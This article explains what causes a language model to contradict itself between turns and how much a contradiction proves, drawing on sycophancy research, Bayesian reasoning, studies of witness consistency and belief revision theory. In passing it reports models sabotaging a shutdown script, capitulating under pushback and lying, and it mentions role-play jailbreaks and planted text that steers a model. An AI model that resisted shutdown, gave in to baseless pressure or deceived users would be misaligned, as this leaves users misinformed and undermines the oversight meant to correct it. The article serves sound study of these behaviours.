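# When an AI model contradicts itself: manipulation, deception, drift or legitimate revision

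## What a contradiction between turns is, and what can cause one

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes gives one answer early in a conversation and an incompatible one later. The change may be a correction. It may also mean that the model tells people what they want to hear, that someone has persuaded it to drop a safeguard, or that one of the answers was a lie.

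A user asks a model whether peace lilies are safe for cats, and the model says they are. The user writes, "I don't think that's right." The model apologises and says that peace lilies are poisonous to cats.

The second answer is true, but that doesn't establish why the model changed its answer, because several causes could produce the same transcript. The objection may have made the model recheck. The model may have been ready to agree with any objection, in which case a similar exchange about a spider plant, which is harmless to cats, would have ended in a false answer. It might have answered "poisonous" in four runs out of ten even without the objection. Or it may have represented the plant as poisonous all along and said otherwise at first.

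### How a model produces its next turn

Each message in a conversation, from the user or from the model, is a turn. A language model has no memory of its own from one turn to the next, so before each reply, the software around it sends it the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. This text is called the context. Anthropic's *working with messages*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, tells them to send the full history every time. OpenAI's *conversation state* describes a similar arrangement, but it also covers the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. When developers manage the history by hand, that reasoning reaches the next turn only if they pass it back. So when the user objects about the peace lily, the context may include the model's old answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

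Having given an answer makes a model more likely to give it again, and a contradiction has to overcome that tendency. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about moral questions with eleven frontier models, and in one condition they deleted the user's objection and asked again. The models reversed themselves much less often than they would have if each answer were independent of the last. Where a model's own answers were split, a bare verdict in the earlier turn cut reversals to about half the rate expected from independent answers, and a verdict with reasons cut them to about 40% of that rate.

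A model can also contradict itself by chance. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less likely token; at zero it always takes the most likely one. Even then the output can still vary. The AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open Qwen model and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the number of requests the server handled at once varied, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore how the results were rounded.

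Queens is in New York City, so that isn't a contradiction. But small differences can matter more elsewhere. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they significantly affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and have a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in models that reason at length, a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

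When a question is clear, a model rarely contradicts itself by chance alone. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 short questions, 20 times each. Frontier models took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The researchers chose questions with high stakes or an obvious good answer, so answers to the vaguer questions of ordinary chat should vary more.

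### What a model states and what it represents

A model's stated answer can differ from what it represents internally as true. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this in small open models. They asked for a politician born in New York City, for instance, and collected wrong answers such as "Hillary Clinton" from models that gave a conflicting birthplace when asked about it separately. These models had the right fact stored. Yang and Jia also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated quiz questions. The probe was poor at separating right and wrong answers about the politicians. A model's internal activity while it gave a wrong answer often looked like that of a model giving a correct one.

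Unprompted, the models retracted at most about a quarter of these errors, mainly when the probe registered the answer as wrong. When Yang and Jia pushed the models' internal activity toward "wrong", the models retracted their answers more than 70% of the time. So in a case like the peace lily, a model can have the right fact stored, give the wrong one and correct itself later without having lied.

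*Inside-Out* (2025) also found a gap between models' internal activity and their outputs. It compared how well each ranked right answers above wrong ones in three models, and the internal measure showed more knowledge, by an average relative gap of 40%. But a model's beliefs are harder to read than that figure suggests. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that four readings of confidence from the same conversations disagreed: the confidence the model stated, the probability of its answer text, a probe, and the model's own estimate that its answer was true. In one small Qwen model, the probe's reading rose both when a wrong answer became right and when it stayed wrong. More capable models may be easier to read. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities such models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict their choices. "Internal belief"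 is best taken as shorthand for whatever these readings pick up, and philosophers dispute whether it is anything more.

Consistent answers can also hide a change. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions in which the model is meant to secretly pick a number from a list of ten. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model which number it had picked. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, named a different number after 43% of turns and changed its number at least once in every game, yet its yes/no answers never contradicted one another. The models kept to the same number only when it was written in the context. One plausible reading is that the model never made a secret choice, but reread the conversation each time and named a number that fitted it.

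### From a chatbot flaw to a safety question

Researchers first studied contradiction as a quality problem. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) reported that their chatbot answered that it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) showed a similar problem in a system trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It answered that it lived in Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and that it was 16, then 18. They attributed the contradictions to the system picking the most likely reply across everyone in its training data, since those people live in different places.

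Researchers then built datasets of contradictions. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) built a training set of about 310,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They used a classifier trained on these pairs to rank a chatbot's contradictory replies lower, and on one test set the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the chatbot's given character fell from 32.5% to 9%. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to write 17,713 dialogues whose ending contradicts something earlier. They had fewer contradictions from chatbots themselves, with 382 as test data. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes an effort to collect these in bulk.

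Nie and colleagues worried mostly that contradictions make conversations jarring and lose users' trust. But they also cited the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim "Do not say what you believe to be false", which is a rule about honesty. The safety question grew out of that concern with honesty. Graham and colleagues, for example, use contradictions to examine "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, and it gave five incompatible accounts of itself in 20 answers to "Who are you? Describe yourself." It is hard to say that such a model has a stable bad character. Researchers also still study contradiction as a flaw in conversation. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for automated graders, includes self-contradiction among an assistant's faults, even when the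 change is as small as "primary factor" becoming "one of several factors".

Definitions vary. Welleck and colleagues counted two remarks as contradictory if one character would be unlikely to make both, so claiming to be a lawyer contradicts claiming to be a doctor, although a person can be both. Graham and colleagues are stricter and call two answers incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. Luo and colleagues formally define answers *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ as contradictory when together they imply a logical falsehood, given that their questions concern the same property. In plain terms, a contradiction between turns is a pair of statements about the same question, made by the model in different turns, that cannot both be true.

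### Contradictions that are only apparent

Many apparent contradictions are answers to different questions. Suppose a user asks for the best way from Paris to Lyon, and the model suggests the train. The user then mentions having to bring a piano, and the model suggests a van. These answers don't conflict, because the piano changed the question. But changed requests also cause real mistakes, so it can be hard to tell a mistake from a reasonable answer to a new question. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that proposing a change partway through a task lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points when the change went through and by 8 when it did not.

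A model may also change its answer because a term has become clearer. Asked whether a tomato is a fruit, it may say yes, then say no when the user explains that the question is about supermarket shelves. The same thing can happen when the stakes are higher. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment in which models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared once other researchers made it explicit that shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

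A hedged first answer can be consistent with a different second one. "It will probably stay dry on Saturday" does not contradict "Take an umbrella." *Who Flips?* (2026) found that answers with more hedging were somewhat more likely to flip when challenged later, though this is a correlation and longer answers also flipped more often. A model with no preference can also give different answers without contradicting itself. If a user insists that it choose between two names for a goldfish, it may choose a different one the next time.

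Role-play can also cause a contradiction. Suppose a student asks the model to argue for compulsory school uniforms as debate practice, then asks what the evidence supports. The two answers may conflict because the model was speaking for a character in the first and giving its own view in the second.

Finally, the model may not have written the earlier message. Suppose a shop's software opens every chat with a stock greeting, "We deliver worldwide", under the model's name. Later, the model reads the delivery table and tells a customer in Norway that the shop does not deliver there. According to Anthropic's guide, earlier turns in the model's voice "don't necessarily need to actually originate from Claude". Huang and Zhang insert such messages to test how an earlier answer affects a later one.

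### Six causes

Excluding those cases, a contradiction can have six causes. They differ in what must be true of the model, the user or both.

Sampling noise is a change of answer caused only by the random draw. It can happen only when the model's probabilities are split between the two answers. It doesn't depend on the user, since the same reversal could have followed a plain request to answer again. Huang and Zhang therefore include a condition with the objection deleted, and subtract the reversals that still occur. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the rate of these reversals reached 26% on some problems. A simple count would have attributed all of them to pressure.

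A revision is legitimate only if the model changes its answer because of a reason that bears on the question. The user may supply evidence, an argument or a clarification, or the model may recheck its work and find an error. Which reasons are good enough is a question for theories of rational belief.

A model capitulates when it changes its answer because of pushback that gives no good reason for the change, where pushback means any user message that disputes the answer. The user may be sincere, and may even be right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines countable cases of capitulation and legitimate revision. In "unsupported yielding", the model abandons a right answer when the user objects without new information, and in "rational updating", it corrects a wrong answer once the user supplies evidence.

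The peace lily case falls into neither class, because the first answer was wrong, the objection gave no reasons, and the second answer was right. Tran's tests on small open models suggest that this is rare for short factual questions. Of 81 answers that were still wrong after one request to answer again, the models corrected two after further requests. Larger models vary. Huang and Zhang found that, when challenged on arithmetic, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

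Drift is a gradual change in a model's answers or behaviour as context builds up, without anyone arguing for the change. In *StateWise* (2026), a small Llama model followed 89% of the user's standing instructions at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* found that neutral clarifications lowered accuracy by about 4 points, even though they didn't change the task or its correct answer. Both papers measure task performance rather than contradiction, but a model that stops following an instruction is likely to contradict what it said while following it. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) draw a similar distinction for users' opinions, between changes caused by evidence and changes caused by a model's nudging, which look alike on the surface.

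Manipulation is when a user deliberately steers the model into saying or doing something it should not. If this defeats a safeguard, it is called a jailbreak. The same message can be manipulation or not, depending on the user's purpose. Suppose a model declines to explain how to open a lock, and the user replies that they are a locksmith. A real locksmith would be clarifying the request, but a burglar who wrote the same reply would be manipulating the model.

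A model lies when it states something while representing the opposite as true. If two turns contradict each other, either one could be the lie. Deception also has an aim, which is to bring about some outcome by causing a false belief in someone.

These causes can combine. A model that gives way while it still represents its first answer as true both capitulates and lies. A manipulator can spread a request over forty turns and rely largely on drift to change the model's answers. Noise and pressure also add up. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded contrary opinion moved answers about 40 percentage points more when a model's own draws were already close to evenly split than when they all agreed. If the model leaned only slightly towards "safe" on the peace lily, very mild pressure could have been enough to reverse its answer, and the reversal would be part noise and part capitulation.

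## How much a contradiction proves

A contradiction can make some of these causes more probable, but it can't by itself show which one produced it. How much more probable a cause becomes depends on how often each cause leads to a contradiction and how common each was to begin with.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to apply here in terms of odds. Suppose that either the model lied in one of its turns (L) or it was honest throughout (H), and that the transcript contains a contradiction (C). Then:

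P(L | C) / P(H | C) = [P(L) / P(H)] × [P(C | L) / P(C | H)]

The left-hand side is the odds that the model lied, given the contradiction. The first bracket is the prior odds, the ratio of conversations containing a lie to honest ones before anyone checks for contradictions. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, how many times as likely a contradiction is when the model lied as when it was honest.

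Suppose one conversation in 100 contains a lie, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 30% of the conversations with a lie contain a contradiction, and 10% of the honest ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so a contradiction triples the odds of a lie to 3 to 99, which is still a probability of only about 3%.

If honest and deceptive conversations contain contradictions equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a contradiction doesn't change the odds of deception. If only 5% of deceptive conversations contain a contradiction, compared with 10% of honest ones, the ratio is one half and a contradiction is weak evidence of honesty.

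A contradiction favours lying over honest revision only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest speakers do. Knowing that liars often contradict themselves isn't enough, because honest speakers may also do so often, as they find mistakes and learn new things.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Prior odds matter just as much for automated detectors, such as those that look for jailbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of manipulated conversations and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones, and that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulated.

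Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are manipulated, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 ordinary conversations. Only 900 of its 20,880 flags, about 4%, are correct.

Now suppose the company runs the same detector only on accounts that have already drawn complaints, where one conversation in 20 is manipulated. Out of a million such conversations, it correctly flags 45,000 and wrongly flags 19,000, so about 70% of the flags are right. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 45 in both cases (90% divided by 2%). Only the prior odds changed, from 1:999 to 1:19.

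Catching more manipulation would barely help in the first case. If a detector caught every manipulated conversation but still had a 2% false alarm rate, less than 5% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that to 47%. Reducing false alarms matters even more because they also do harm.

A second detector can also help if it makes its mistakes independently of the first. If it also had the same error rates, about two thirds of the conversations that both flagged would be manipulated. But two detectors that react to the same reversal don't make independent mistakes, so the second flag would add little.

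### What came between the two turns

The messages between two contradictory answers are often the best clue to why a model changed its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied these messages systematically. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and said how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

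When Gemma's first answer was visible and the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed it. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time. In that set-up, a reversal after disagreement is very unlikely to be noise.

Huang and Zhang's tests without an objection showed that other models and questions are noisier. If a model reverses itself in 10% of reruns without an objection and in 40% with one, roughly a quarter of the reversals that follow an objection would have happened anyway.

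A change clearly caused by disagreement may still be unjustified. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, so its advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not affect the model's confidence. Yet when Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer from it, Gemma switched more than half the time after such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, with the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

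An ordinary case shows how the likelihood of each of the six causes changes. A model tells a tenant that the lease allows a dog, and later says it doesn't.

If the tenant only asked the same question again, capitulation is unlikely, because the tenant didn't disagree with the first answer. Noise is the most likely explanation, though the model may have caught a mistake. Drift becomes more plausible the longer the conversation has run.

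If the tenant wrote "Are you sure?", capitulation becomes much more likely. The question may instead have made the model recheck its answer and legitimately revise it, and signs of rechecking in the reply would make this explanation more likely.

If the tenant gave an argument, such as "Clause 9 mentions animals", legitimate revision is more likely, but how much more depends on the argument. A model that gives way to bad arguments as readily as good ones is capitulating. A manipulator may also argue at length, for example to get a letter that misstates the lease.

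If the tenant uploaded the lease, anyone can check whether it bans dogs. If it does, legitimate revision is by far the best explanation. If it has no clause about dogs, something else caused the change. A document can also contain text that someone planted to steer the model, which would be manipulation even if the tenant didn't know about it.

If the tenant asked the model to answer as the landlord's lawyer, the two answers may not contradict each other, because the model gave the second one while playing a role. But if the model had first refused to answer, the same request would make manipulation more likely, since role-play is a well-known way to get around safeguards.

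None of these messages raises the odds of a lie much. A reason to lie would raise them more, such as an instruction from the landlord's company to tell tenants that pets are welcome.

### Whether inconsistency marks human liars

Psychologists have measured how often liars and truth-tellers contradict themselves. In a typical experiment, some participants stage a theft and must deny it, others do something innocent, and an interviewer questions both groups. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 257 results from 52 such studies, with about 4,370 participants. It measures the gap between liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

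Liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers from one statement to the next, with a gap of only 0.05. The data were nearly ten times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. Changes between a person's statements are the closest human counterpart to a model's contradictions between turns, and this result suggests that a changed story is almost no evidence of whether the speaker is lying.

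Liars were slightly less consistent than truth-tellers within a single statement (0.22), but that result was fragile and came mainly from rare contradictions. The result was inconclusive for suspects who gave separate accounts of the same event. Liars and truth-tellers differed much more in how well their statements matched outside evidence (1.38). That difference was larger still when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually, which gave liars the chance to contradict it.

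Psychologists explain the similarity between statements with the "repeat versus reconstruct" account, in which liars prepare a story and repeat it, while truth-tellers rebuild the event from memory each time and recall different details on different occasions. Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013) point out in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* that good liars may therefore be more consistent than people telling the truth.

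Montes, Sanmarco and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Persistence of Central and Peripherical Information in Honest Witness*, found support for the part of this account that concerns truth-tellers. They asked 102 adults to describe an event from their own lives twice, at least a week apart. The core of each story stayed the same, but contradictions about peripheral details were common, and it was nearly universal for some details to appear in only one telling. The experiment included no liars, so it measured how often truth-tellers contradict themselves but not how often liars do, and a likelihood ratio needs both.

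How often liars contradict themselves depends on how easily they can repeat their earlier answers. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, interviewers made this harder by asking narrow questions, some about trivial details, and requesting quick answers. They also left a longer gap before the second interview and didn't tell participants there would be one. Under those conditions, liars were less consistent than truth-tellers and gave more evasive answers. The likelihood ratio of a contradiction therefore depends on how the interviewer asks the questions.

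### What one contradiction says about the rest of an account

Honest people also make mistakes, so a contradiction might be a sign of poor memory. In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015) showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet theft and took statements from them the same day and a week later. They also asked 81 Dutch detectives, who had interviewed witnesses for almost 13 years on average, to estimate how accurate such statements would be.

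| Kind of detail | Actual accuracy | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both statements | 92% | 55% |
| Only in the first statement | 86% | 38% |
| Only in the second statement | 86% | 29% |
| Second version of a contradicted detail | 40% | 25% |

A new detail was more than twice as likely to be right as a contradicted one, but the detectives expected it to be nearly as unreliable. Contradictions made up about 3% of the details in the second statement, far fewer than the detectives expected. They guessed 19% if they had not yet had their course's lessons on interviewing witnesses, and 30% if they had.

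Logic partly explains why contradicted details have low accuracy. If a witness says that a robber was clean-shaven and later that he had a beard, at least one version is wrong, so the two together can't be more than 50% accurate. The contradiction alone doesn't prove that the witness is also wrong about the gun.

A contradiction in a witness's account is only weak evidence that the rest of the account is inaccurate. Krix and colleagues found that witnesses with more contradictions were less accurate in the rest of their account, but the correlation was −0.32, which means that contradictions account for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation). In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (1999), witnesses watched a film of a robbery and gave two interviews two weeks apart, and no single measure of consistency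 explained more than 10% of the variation in overall accuracy. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people process the parts of a complex event almost independently, so a witness's error about a face is a poor guide to their memory of a weapon.

Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, disagree. They had students memorise pictures or objects on a table and then list them several times within the hour. Students who listed more items on one test but not the other tended to be less accurate on the items they listed both times. The correlation was −0.55, though it weakened to −0.25 without outliers. They suggest that some people are more willing to report memories they are unsure of, which leads to more errors and more variation between tests.

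Their test was simpler than real testimony, and it counted items that people recalled on one occasion but not another, rather than contradictions. Still, *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of how people judge one another's memory, seems to go slightly too far when it reports that inconsistencies are now thought to reveal "little or nothing" about the rest of a witness's testimony. Many contradictions give a modest reason to doubt a witness's other claims, though a single one gives hardly any.

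### Prior inconsistent statements in court

Courts give inconsistency more weight than this. According to Montes and colleagues, judges in Spain assess an accuser's credibility partly by whether the account has stayed the same. In the United States, lawyers have long used witnesses' earlier, conflicting statements to attack their credibility. Whether a jury may also treat those statements as true is a separate question, because out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert usually count as hearsay.

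The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called the federal exemption for these statements "very limited". The exemption covered only statements made in a formal proceeding, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains. In an order of April 8, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that restriction, effective December 1, 2026. From that date, juries in federal trials may consider either version as evidence of what happened, provided the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about the earlier one.

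Under another federal rule, summarised in the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, lawyers generally can't bring in outside evidence of a witness's earlier statement until the witness has had a chance to explain or deny it. This is a sensible precaution because the witness may have learned something between the two statements.

### Where the comparison with models fails

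Some of these findings should carry over to language models. When a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one is wrong, just as with a witness. For models too, outside evidence is probably a better test of honesty than repeated questioning. If a model says it ran a program's tests and they passed, checking the log of its commands is better than asking it again.

But the "repeat versus reconstruct" distinction doesn't transfer well to models. A human liar has to remember the story, while a lying model can reread it in the context, and an honest model doesn't need to reconstruct what it said either. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer, Gemma went against that answer 85% of the time after opposing advice, compared with 39% when the answer was visible. Gemma wasn't just copying the answer it saw. In a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even, it changed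 the displayed answer 9% of the time when that answer was its own, and 75% of the time when the researchers had swapped in a wrong one.

Asking a model the same question in a new conversation, where its earlier answer isn't in the context, may be the closest match to a human interview. Even then, the model differs from a witness because it has no memory of an event, only what it learned in training and what the context contains. When a user asks why it changed its answer, it may have only the transcript to go on, so its explanation can be a guess about its earlier turn. An opportunity to explain is therefore less useful with a model than with a witness.

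A model's errors may also be less independent than a witness's. A witness who is wrong about a robber's beard can still remember the gun correctly. But if a model drops a correct answer about a lease because someone wrote "Are you sure?", the same tendency could affect its answers about tax or medicine. So one clear case of capitulation may be stronger evidence against a model's other answers than one contradiction is against the rest of a witness's testimony.

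Psychologists can interview a witness for the first time only once, so they have to estimate likelihood ratios from groups of other people. With a model, researchers can rerun the same conversation hundreds of times, with and without the objection, and count the reversals to measure directly how much the objection mattered. Doing the same for lying is harder, because they would first need conversations in which they knew that the model had lied.

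## When changing an answer is rational

Rerunning a conversation shows how much an objection changes a model's answer, but not how much the answer should have changed. Philosophers have long asked how much people should change their minds when someone objects, and some of their answers are exact enough to test on a model. But they disagree about how much weight to give someone else's disagreement, a question that matters a lot for chatbots.

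### Updating degrees of belief

Bayesian epistemology deals with credences, or degrees of belief, and its rule for changing them is conditionalisation. If someone learns a piece of evidence E and nothing else, their new credence in any claim A should equal their old credence in A on the supposition that E is true:

q(A) = p(A | E)

Here p stands for the old credences and q for the new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. The reasoner first sets to zero the credence of every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

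Suppose a user asks which day a small museum closes, and the model assigns probabilities of 50% to Monday, 30% to Tuesday and 20% to Sunday. It answers "Monday". The user then proves that the museum opens on Mondays. Monday's probability drops to zero, and the other two rise to 60% and 40%, keeping their ratio of three to two. The model should now say "probably Tuesday", so the rule requires it to contradict itself.

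This version treats the evidence as certain. If a blurry photo leaves the model only 90% sure that the museum opens on Mondays, it can use a more general rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. His rule averages the credences the model would have if the evidence were true and if it were false, weighted by how likely each now is. The result is 10% for Monday, 54% for Tuesday and 36% for Sunday. Under the strict version, an agent can never lose a certainty, so Monday would stay at zero even if the photo turned out to show another museum.

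A common complaint about conditionalisation is that it doesn't specify initial credences, so two agents who start with different ones can both follow it perfectly and draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For a language model, the more serious gap is that it doesn't account for changes in credence that come from reasoning without new evidence. *Conditionalization*, a chapter written for the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, describes the "problem of old evidence", in which a scientist notices that a theory entails a fact everyone already knew. This seems to support the theory, but the scientist's credence in the fact was already 1, so conditionalising on it changes nothing.

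A model that multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418, then rechecks and gets 408, is in a similar position. It has learned nothing new about the world. The laws of probability give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian would have answered 408 to begin with. One way around this is to treat the second calculation's result as an observation. That makes the correction rational, but someone has to estimate how reliable rechecking is.

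### Giving up as little as possible

The AGM model deals with plain beliefs instead of credences. It takes its name from the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), who set it out in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything they logically imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised 2026) describes three operations on this set:

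- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes what conflicts with it.

The standard definition of revision combines the other two operations: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first stops believing that p is false, then adds p to its beliefs.

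Suppose a model has told a traveller that a ferry runs every weekday and that today is a weekday. The traveller reports that there is no ferry today. The model can't only delete "there is a ferry today", because its other two statements imply it, so it must also give up one of those. Logic alone doesn't determine which one, so AGM theorists rank beliefs by how entrenched they are, and the agent gives up the least entrenched. Gärdenfors proposed keeping beliefs with more explanatory power, such as laws of nature, over single facts.

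The guiding idea is minimal change, which means an agent should give up beliefs only when it has to, and then as few as possible. The formal rules don't fully capture this, because they allow an agent to discard all its earlier beliefs whenever new information contradicts any of them. A model could drop its advice about hotels because it was wrong about the ferry and still satisfy the rules. Later theorists added conditions to protect unrelated beliefs.

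The rules can also restore too many beliefs. Under one of them, Recovery, an agent who removes a belief and then adds it back should regain everything it lost. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later says that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, although its only source was the novel.

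The rule that causes the most trouble for chatbots is Success, which requires the agent to always accept new information. If a model treated each user's claim as new information, AGM would require it to give way every time. In a variant called credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only sentences from a credible set and ignores the rest. But the theory doesn't specify which sentences are credible, and that is usually what the model and the user disagree about. A simpler repair is to treat the new information as the fact that the user made the claim. When a user writes "the ferry is cancelled", the model learns for certain only that the user wrote this. It can accept that and still assess how strongly it supports the claim.

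Theorists also distinguish revision from updating, which means changing beliefs because the world has changed. Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. They should conclude that there is no magazine if they learn that the item was a book, but not if they learn that somebody has since put a book there. Similarly, "the ferry is on time" at nine and "the ferry is delayed" at ten may reflect a change in the world rather than a change of mind.

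### Doubting one's own reasoning

An objection without reasons provides little evidence about the question itself. At most it suggests that the model made a mistake. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has handled their other evidence. In a standard example, a pilot works out that there is enough fuel, then learns that the cabin air is thin enough to make pilots miscalculate without noticing. The thin air doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, but it seems the pilot should become less confident that there is enough.

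However, the pilot may have calculated correctly. If so, the gauges and the arithmetic support the answer as strongly as ever, and a pilot who starts to doubt it no longer believes what the evidence supports. Some philosophers conclude that the pilot should stay confident. Others think that two requirements of rationality conflict in this case.

The best-studied source of such doubt is disagreement with a peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally likely to be right. In David Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen and Adam Elga defend conciliatory views, on which each friend should become much less confident because, if they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has an independent reason to favour their own figure. Thomas Kelly has defended more steadfast views, arguing that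 what the evidence supports still counts, so the friend who did the sum correctly may be entitled to more confidence than the one who didn't.

Kelly also points out that if peers only had to meet in the middle, two people who had both misread the evidence could become rational by averaging their mistakes. Able philosophers disagree about conciliatory views, so anyone who holds one should apparently doubt it. Elga replies that a policy on disagreement has to exempt itself, which can look arbitrary. But steadfast views are hard to put into practice. The friend who got the sum wrong feels as sure as the one who got it right, so neither can settle the disagreement by saying "I did it correctly."

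For a yes/no question, the conciliatory view gives a specific credence when both parties' track records are known. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and so is a user who judges independently. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the model's credence in its answer should fall to 50%. If the user is right 60% of the time, it should fall only to 73%, and if the user guesses at random, it should stay at 80%. Users are rarely a model's peers on every subject. A user probably knows less than a frontier model about the periodic table, but more about what their own landlord said.

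### Is bare pushback evidence?

Tests of capitulation often rest on the premise that an objection without reasons is not evidence. Whether that is true depends on when users object. Suppose that a model is 80% sure of its answers and is right about 80% of them, and that users object to 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | User objects | User doesn't object | Total |
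|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Of the 34 answers that draw an objection, 16 are right, so an objection should lower the model's confidence to 47%. Even without reasons, the objection is evidence, because users object to wrong answers 4.5 times as often as to right ones.

Now suppose the user is a tester who writes "I don't think that's right" after every answer. The objection is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model should stay 80% confident. An objection can even support an answer. If many users believe a myth, they might object to 60% of right answers about it and only 10% of wrong ones. In that case, an objection should raise the model's confidence from 80% to 96%.

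So the premise is false as a general rule, though it holds in some settings, including any experiment in which a script objects to every answer. A model can't easily tell a script from a sincere user, so losing some confidence when a script objects may be a sensible response to what objections usually mean.

This drop in confidence doesn't justify a full reversal. On a yes/no question, a drop to 47% makes the other answer slightly more likely, but with these objection rates a model should switch only if its initial confidence was below about 82%. On an open question, such as who wrote a song, the remaining 53% may be spread over dozens of names, and the first answer may still be the best guess. In both cases, the model should say that it is no longer sure, because a confident apology followed by a confident new answer would overstate what it has learned.

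A repeated objection shouldn't count as much as the first one. If the model treated a repeated "No, you're wrong" from the same user as an independent objection, its confidence would fall again, from 47% to 16%. But someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right, unless they have checked something in between.

These rates are invented. The real ones must vary by user and subject, and a model would need a rough idea of them to know how much weight to give an objection.

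### The martingale property

Before the user replies, the model in the table has a 34% chance of hearing an objection, which would take its confidence to 47%. It has a 66% chance of hearing none, which would take it to 97%, since 64 of those 66 answers are right. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 80%, exactly where the model started. This is true of any claim H and any set of possible observations e:

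Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

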